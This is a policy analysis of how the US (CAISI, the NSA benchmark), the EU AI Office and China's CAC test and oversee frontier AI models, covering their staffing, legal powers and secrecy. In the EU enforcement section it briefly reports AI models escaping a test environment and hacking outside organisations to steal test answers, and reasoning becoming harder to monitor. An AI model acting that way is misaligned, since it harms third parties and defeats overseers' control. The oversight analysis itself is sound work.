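On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, the leading role in judging models' hacking abilities. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and other accounts said officials had told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, a weak, second-hand source, attributed the instruction to Cairncross. The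 Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* described reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to control this area of policy.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let CAISI publish its findings where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that public findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

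By then a larger dispute had begun. On 12 June, Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The restriction covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled access to both models. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it.

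Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. CAISI was well placed to investigate this, and it seems to have tested the model days before the ban. Fall also reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Yet Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people the president listens to, including the former AI czar David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

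Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials soon after the ban, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access. In late June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing significant progress on the risks. The department ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

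When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a new classifier, which it said blocked more than 99% of attempts to use a technique described in an Amazon report. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that had worried the officials behind the ban. Both views could be right, since strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. But CAISI has not published a report, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's summary of tests of its own model.

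The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned after three months. An official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

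Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are plausible. After the Mythos and Fable decision, it is hard to argue that CAISI was better off at a distance from the White House. But CAISI has largely lost a protection that UK AISI still has. UK AISI is also close to the centre of government, but it publishes some of its results, so a minister who misrepresented them would risk being caught.

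### The Chinese model report that CAISI still published

CAISI published at least one assessment after the reported instruction to stop. It covered GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, and NIST posted the results on 17 July, more than five weeks after the first reports of the instruction.

The most likely explanation is that the instruction did not cover Chinese models, or that officials made an exception for this one. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so a report on it would not reveal any American company's secrets. CAISI's official duties also include assessing foreign models, and its findings on Chinese models suit the administration's aim of staying ahead of China. Alternatively, the White House may have relaxed the instruction after Budd's letter. If so, the change was limited, because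 ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a rare view of what CAISI can do with full access to a model. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

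CAISI compares models on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves 50% of a set of tasks, a model scoring 100 points higher would solve about 64% of them, and a model scoring 400 points higher would solve about 91%. CAISI shows the uncertainty around its scores, so readers can judge whether a small lead is meaningful.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results on safeguards. The model would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but it seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. However, CAISI tested only attacks made through prompts, and it warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

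CAISI took 22 days to produce this assessment of a model it could download. It evidently has the skill to evaluate a near-frontier model and explain the limits of its results. But to evaluate American companies' unreleased models, it depends on what each company provides, and the public may never see its findings.

### A classified test for hacking ability

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) created a separate route for testing frontier models. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold after consulting CISA and several other officials.

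NIST, and through it CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the system, and even that was added late. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compared the order with a May draft and found that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult.

The system is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would count as a covered frontier model. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools. The order expressly rules out using the system to require a licence or approval for new models.

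The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days would give evaluators much more time than the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be enough for an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, though not for building a new cyber range. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer much less.

The benchmark also covers only hacking, whereas Executive Order 14110 covered biological weapons and self-replication too. Under the new order, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but only in unclassified evaluations.

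The Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It noted that the order provided no new money and did not make clear who would have the resources to do the technical work. It added that the sensitive details the government would collect about many models could attract foreign spies.

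The administration said it had completed the framework for developers by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

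The framework should contain the terms on which companies share their models, including rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether government testers get a helpful-only version of the model and its full reasoning, or something closer to the public product. In August it was also unclear whether any foreign government, including Britain's, could qualify as a trusted partner.

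It is also unclear who checks the companies' other promises. In late September the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with Trump, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### The case for secrecy, and what it costs

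There are good reasons to keep some of this testing classified. Detailed results on how a model broke into a system could help criminals do the same. A secret benchmark is also harder for developers to train on, whether deliberately or through questions that leak into the training data. The NSA can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack networks, and few civilian testers have anything comparable. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to protect their secrets. UK AISI keeps much of its own work private for similar reasons.

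In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raised the main objection, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsiders to catch its errors. She proposed that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the evaluations, while cleared government agencies keep the final decision.

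Errors in AI testing are common enough to make this a serious concern. OpenAI corrected health scores after misconfiguring a test, and UK AISI found that a router error had made Zero Energy easier than intended. Both disclosed the errors publicly, so readers could adjust their conclusions. A similar mistake in the NSA's benchmark could put a dangerous model below the threshold, and the developer would then have no reason under the framework to give the government early access. Colleagues with security clearances might spot the problem, but they would have less varied expertise than outside readers and less reason to challenge their own agency.

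The NSA may also have a stake in the result. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that wants to use a model might be reluctant to upset its developer, but it would also have a strong interest in knowing what rivals could do with the same model. It is hard to predict how these interests would affect the NSA's judgement.

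Much of the harm from secrecy is avoidable. UK AISI described Zero Energy's design, the number of runs, the results and the main flaws without publishing instructions for breaking into networks. The NSA could probably release similar information about its method, such as how many attempts it makes and how it checks its grading, while keeping the test itself secret. Keeping the unclassified framework from the public is harder to defend on security grounds. The AI Now Institute criticised an arrangement in which only the participating technology companies know the rules for reviewing their own models.

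### What more money would buy

Supporters of CAISI have proposed budgets that range from slightly larger than today's to about ten times as large.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would authorise $20 million and write CAISI's existence and duties into law. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by the summer, and it had lost most of its Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws. Both bills would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

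The most detailed plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It calls the enlarged centre "CAISI+" and would give it 80 to 150 technical staff, its own secure computing and a direct role in advising the president during emergencies.

| Proposal | Cost | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million, including $5 million of a loan | Current testing by a few dozen staff |
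| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Slightly more of the same work, with a legal footing |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | A much larger centre that also licenses auditors |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, highly secure computing and emergency assessments |

The $20 million would be twice CAISI's present appropriation but only a third more than it has this year including the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Legal status might be more valuable than the money, because people are more likely to leave a good job for an agency they expect to last. If the $100 million were annual, it would exceed the UK AISI budget that Transformer compared with CAISI's, but not the larger sums Britain has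 promised since.

CAISI+ would be expensive to set up mainly because of security. Some tests require a government to hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The plan therefore includes a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by hostile states. Less sensitive tests would use computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

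The facility could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips. Even if they were no faster than A100s, 512 of them could match the 200,000 chip-hours of OpenAI's automated red-teaming in about 16 days, which would fit into a 30-day testing period. With 128 chips it would take 65 days. Newer chips would be faster, but the centre would also need its chips for other tests.

### Too weak or too small?

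Transformer argues that CAISI already has the right expertise and that its main problem is a lack of authority. No law requires federal agencies or AI companies to listen to it. On this view, a larger budget would improve CAISI's reports, but officials could still ignore them. The Mythos and Fable decision supports this argument. The government could make a company take two models offline and had people who could test them, but the tests seem to have had little effect on how it used that power.

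The opposing view is that CAISI is too small to earn much influence. According to Transformer, the OpenAI and Anthropic system cards that list UK AISI's findings include none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since the lists are incomplete and American testers had earlier helped find serious flaws in Claude's safeguards. But it is what one would expect if UK AISI's larger team had more time to look for flaws. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

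Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so a lack of legal authority can't by itself explain why CAISI has less influence. Apart from its size, UK AISI's main advantage is steady political support. CAISI has had three leaders in a year, counting its acting head, and its political superiors have restricted what it can publish. Its most urgent problem is therefore its standing within the government. It would help to write CAISI's duties into law and to require officials to consider its findings before they restrict or clear a model.

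CAISI's small staff would also soon become a problem if officials began to rely on those findings. CAISI has agreements with several companies, each of which may release several models a year, and it also tests Chinese models. A few dozen people could not study all of these models as closely as the British studied GPT-6.2 Astra. The American car safety regulator, which ABC News offered as a comparison, crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. None of the proposals would give CAISI all three roles. The CAISI+ plan would greatly increase CAISI's capacity, but it would only study whether CAISI needs powers to demand access to models or compel companies to give it information.

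Bullock expects that Congress may do little until an accident or a frightening new AI ability creates demand for action. Money would then come quickly, but testing capacity would take longer to build. The CAISI+ plan allows at least 18 months for the centre to reach full strength, because it would first have to recruit experts and build a secure facility.

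## The European Union: broad legal powers and a small safety unit

The European Union has the authority that CAISI lacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand their documents, test their models and fine them. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and about 40 people work in the unit that must judge whether a developer's evidence is sound.

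### What a developer must send

The AI Act requires developers to test their most advanced models, including by red-teaming, but most of the reporting details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can follow this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed by May, when *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reviewed the rules.

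Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each model that could pose a "systemic risk". Commission guidance names four such risks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026): biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, the report must include:

- all evaluation results that bear on these risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans and of other versions of the model
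- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- the access and resources that the developer gave to its own testers and to outside ones
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using any
- the developer's case for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would no longer hold

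This is more than most system cards offer. The rule about random examples is especially useful, because it stops a developer from choosing only the transcripts that make its tests look sound. But if an automatic grader misjudged one answer in ten, five random examples would include none of its mistakes 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and would need to for any result that an important decision depends on.

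The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks. The interim report doesn't have to contain the full test results, so officials may not see them until three weeks after the public starts using the model. The developer does not need anyone's approval to launch. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines its case for safety.

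Companies that haven't signed the code must still document their tests and give the AI Office the documents if it asks. The Commission has told them to expect more requests than signatories receive.

### The powers in force since August 2026

Developers have had to obey the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year. It can now do so under four articles of the Act.

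| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a developer's documentation and other information | It needs the information to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
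| 101 | Fine a developer | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. Christoph gave a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the article contains no such tier. The AI Act's better-known fines of up to 7% are for prohibited uses of AI.

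Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, officials can demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. A regulation on how to run evaluations has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that a draft would have let officials inspect model weights and the computers hosting them.

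The regulation's opening recitals, on EUR-Lex, call for the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. Doing this takes expertise, because an official who doesn't know that developers keep helpful-only versions of their models might order access to the public product instead.

Article 93 ties legal power to technical capacity even more closely. The article, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. If nobody can carry out a convincing evaluation, the Commission can't use that part of the article. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such explicit condition, but the Commission would still want strong evidence before taking a product away from millions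 of users.

### Who works at the AI Office

Shortly before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

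Later counts are similar. The Next Web put the unit at 36 people in July. The New York Times put it at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Most of the office's other staff have little to do with frontier risks. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and AI for social good.

The safety unit works alongside a unit for regulation and compliance. The two units had 71 staff when enforcement began, and the Commission expected them to gain about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report by McNeil (2026), described an expansion by 38 people as already under way in July. This is probably the same recruitment, in which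 case most of the new staff had yet to arrive when enforcement began.

Hiring has been slow from the start. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that applications took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were taxed lightly. UK AISI's top salary is well above that range, and AI companies pay far more than either.

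The AI Office can also hire only EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. UK AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few European citizens have the right skills and that many who do move to the United States or to AI hubs such as London and Paris. Higher pay alone would not solve this problem, because the jobs would still be in Brussels and closed to most of the world's experts.

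The office has nevertheless recruited some good people. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, was the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from UK AISI. But at least two of the office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

Senior posts took longer to fill. The safety unit still had no permanent head in autumn 2025. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps with model testing, closed in December 2024. About 20 months later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

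Outside experts add to this capacity. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, which may prompt it to evaluate a model. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. However, the panel is new, and its members advise the office rather than work there. In late November the members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, hacking, biological risks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

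The AI Office also uses external evaluators. The Next Web reported that these evaluators and the office's own staff had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before enforcement began. Christoph considered the pool of independent people qualified to assess frontier models even smaller than the safety unit.

### An illustrative estimate of the workload

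Below is an illustrative estimate of how much checking 40 people could do. The figure of 40 staff comes from the Commission, but the number of reports and the time spent on each are assumptions.

Suppose eight developers each send six new or updated Model Reports a year, for a total of 48. Two people who know machine learning and statistics read each report, along with a specialist for each of the four systemic risks. If these six people take two weeks to read the report and question the developer, that is 12 person-weeks. Independent retesting by ten people for four weeks takes another 40 person-weeks. Forty staff who each work 44 weeks a year provide 1,760 person-weeks.

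| Task | Person-weeks per report | Person-weeks for 48 reports | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and questioning | 12 | 576 | 33% |
| Independent retesting | 40 | 1,920 | 109% |
| Both | 52 | 2,496 | 142% |

On these assumptions, the unit could read every report closely but could not retest every model, even if its staff did nothing else. Four weeks is a reasonable guess for retesting, since CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, but the size of the team is more uncertain. Building new tests would also take much longer than running existing ones, as UK AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy showed.

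The staff also write guidance, develop tests and pursue possible violations. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act made the AI Office responsible for many AI products built on a developer's own model as well. If half of the unit's time is available for Model Reports, it has 880 person-weeks a year for them. Reading the reports takes 576, and the remaining 304 are enough to retest seven models. With the 36 staff that The Next Web counted, the unit could retest only five.

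Annual totals also don't show busy periods. Anthropic and OpenAI published their long system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Astra two days apart, and both cards cover biology. A unit with only one or two biologists would have fallen behind on both, however many cybersecurity experts it had.

Five MEPs from several parties warned the Commission in May that the office's planned resources didn't match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a German MEP, had earlier called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Those units have 71 staff, and will have about 111 once the Commission fills the new posts. If 160 people spent half their time on Model Reports, they would have 3,520 person-weeks, enough to read and retest all 48. But some of the 160 would be lawyers, and the number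 of reports could easily grow by 2030.

### The first enforcement case

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, just after two developers disclosed incidents of the kind the Act is meant to prevent. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

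The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how companies stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

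These are sensible questions for an office with few testers. For example, a developer's answer about outside access would help officials decide how much weight to give an external report, such as Apollo's on Astra.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

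That decision suggests officials read the documents critically and could recognise what was missing. It also shows a limit of voluntary disclosure. Two companies that had signed the code, and had good reason to appear cooperative after an embarrassing summer, still didn't give the regulator enough information to assess what had happened.

The Scientific Panel helped write the questions about the incidents. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. A regulator that asked only about the publicised hacks might learn little beyond what the companies had already announced. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

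OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December, and the Commission was still assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. In the more than four months since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, it had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and rated both Critical for hacking.

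A legal dispute could slow the case further. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and generally does not cover testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If those lawyers are right, the Commission has its weakest powers at the stage when developers run their most dangerous tests, often with safeguards switched off. Hiring more evaluators would not resolve this legal question.

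### Relying on developers' definitions

Even a large staff would have to decide what standard to apply. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office depends too much on developers' own standards. The code specifies which subjects companies must cover, but largely lets them decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when they have tested enough. A company can therefore comply without revealing that it made these choices or what the alternatives were.

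One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. This is a choice about whether overestimating or underestimating a model's ability is worse, though it can look like a routine scoring method. Another is OpenAI's release of Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but they couldn't settle how much of that change is acceptable.

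She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make such judgements. Companies would remain free to make their own choice at each point but would have to explain it. Officials could then compare companies' choices and ask outliers to justify theirs. They would see at once, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for the same virology test.

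Her argument is strongest where a value judgement determines the conclusion. It is weaker as an argument against hiring more experts, because it often takes an expert to notice the judgement. A list of these judgements would make them easier to find, but somebody at the AI Office would still have to work out which ones affected the result.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups warn that the strictest duties rely on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing they used and how their models scored. Comparing definitions wouldn't help if those figures were wrong. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

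### Can legal power make up for a small staff?

The AI Office can use its legal powers to shift much of its evaluation work to developers. If a developer reports 300 failed attempts to break its safeguards, the Office can require it to hand over the transcripts and explain how many different techniques it tried. The developer risks a large fine if its answers are misleading. UK AISI can also ask for the transcripts, but the company can refuse.

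Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, according to Martino Lena, although the institute had tested the first version. The AI Office also had trouble with Mythos while access was voluntary, but since August it has been possible to fine a developer that refuses a formal request. The Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer could still keep a model out of Europe or give the office access only after release.

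Fines for misleading answers, however, deter only companies that expect to be caught. Officials who can't tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or weak elicitation won't know that an answer is misleading, and a longer report may lead to more misunderstandings. Formal cases also take up staff time. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce. Technical staff would have to defend their evidence against companies with far larger teams.

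The Commission relies first on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss the developer's tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve for cases where talking isn't enough. There is a good case for this approach. A conversation with the engineers who ran a test can clear up in an afternoon what might take weeks of formal letters, which is a considerable time saving for an office with 40 safety staff. Companies may also be more open when they don't expect every remark to become evidence.

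The dialogues had been running for a year before the summer's incidents, in which two participants' models hacked outside organisations. Talks can't fairly be expected to prevent every failure. The later finding that the companies' voluntary documents were insufficient is a more direct reason to doubt that cooperation alone will get officials what they need. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he wanted.

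The Commission can combine dialogue with compulsion. If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph thinks this can bring real changes without years of litigation, provided the commitments are specific. He also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and other platforms began to take compliance more seriously even though nobody paid a fine in the first year. But the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience from competition cases.

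The AI Office could get the most from its small staff by retesting a few models thoroughly without telling developers in advance which results it will check, much as tax authorities use audits. On the assumptions above, seven retests a year would cover about 15% of Model Reports. For a company the size of Alphabet, a 15% chance of a €9 billion fine is an expected cost of roughly €1.3 billion, far more than the cost of running the tests properly. The actual deterrent would be smaller, because the Commission would rarely impose the maximum fine and might not fine an honest mistake at all. Retests too crude to find errors would have almost no deterrent effect, so the new posts in 2027 will do the most good if they go to people who can design and run tests.

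## China's filing system: what providers submit and who checks it

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first complete a procedure called filing. It sends a safety assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online services and generative AI, and officials test the service before it launches. In the EU, a developer can launch a model without anyone's approval. Companies had completed 1,245 filings in China by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC notice that lists new filings.

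Chinese officials therefore routinely get the early access that UK AISI has to negotiate, and unlike UK AISI, they can keep a service offline. But they test mostly for political and social content.

### From application to launch

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, took effect on 15 August 2023 and are the legal basis for filing. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this includes ordinary public chatbots and image generators. The rules exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it in its own research without filing.

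The Interim Measures say little about the procedure itself. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for companies in that city, describes six steps:

1. The company notifies the CAC office of its province and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, including the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
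3. It assesses the model, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts.
4. It sends the documents and account details to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or changes the model and tries again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start a new filing.

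The company has to supply test accounts both with and without its additional content filter. This is sensible because officials who saw only the filtered product could learn little about the underlying model. But switching off the filter presumably leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so reviewers do not get a helpful-only version.

Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, compared the two views and drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's view better. Officials could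 test a model over several rounds, with the company retraining it each time. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, since it could always adjust the model and try again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects filings.

Products that call an already filed model need only register with a local CAC office, and 955 had done so by the end of October 2026. Guangzhou does not ask these companies for a safety assessment report. This saves a lot of duplicate work, but it relies on a model behaving much the same in every product. That is risky, because Anthropic's self-harm tests of Fable 5.1 gave very different results in its app and through its API.

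After launch, the company must display its filing number. If it discovers that its service is producing illegal content, the Interim Measures require it to stop the output, retrain the model and report the problem. Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

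The CAC does use its powers after launch. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of one CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The number of non-compliant products is more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. Some of the 14,000 may have filed properly and broken other rules, but the gap is large enough that many AI products seem to reach the public without a review.

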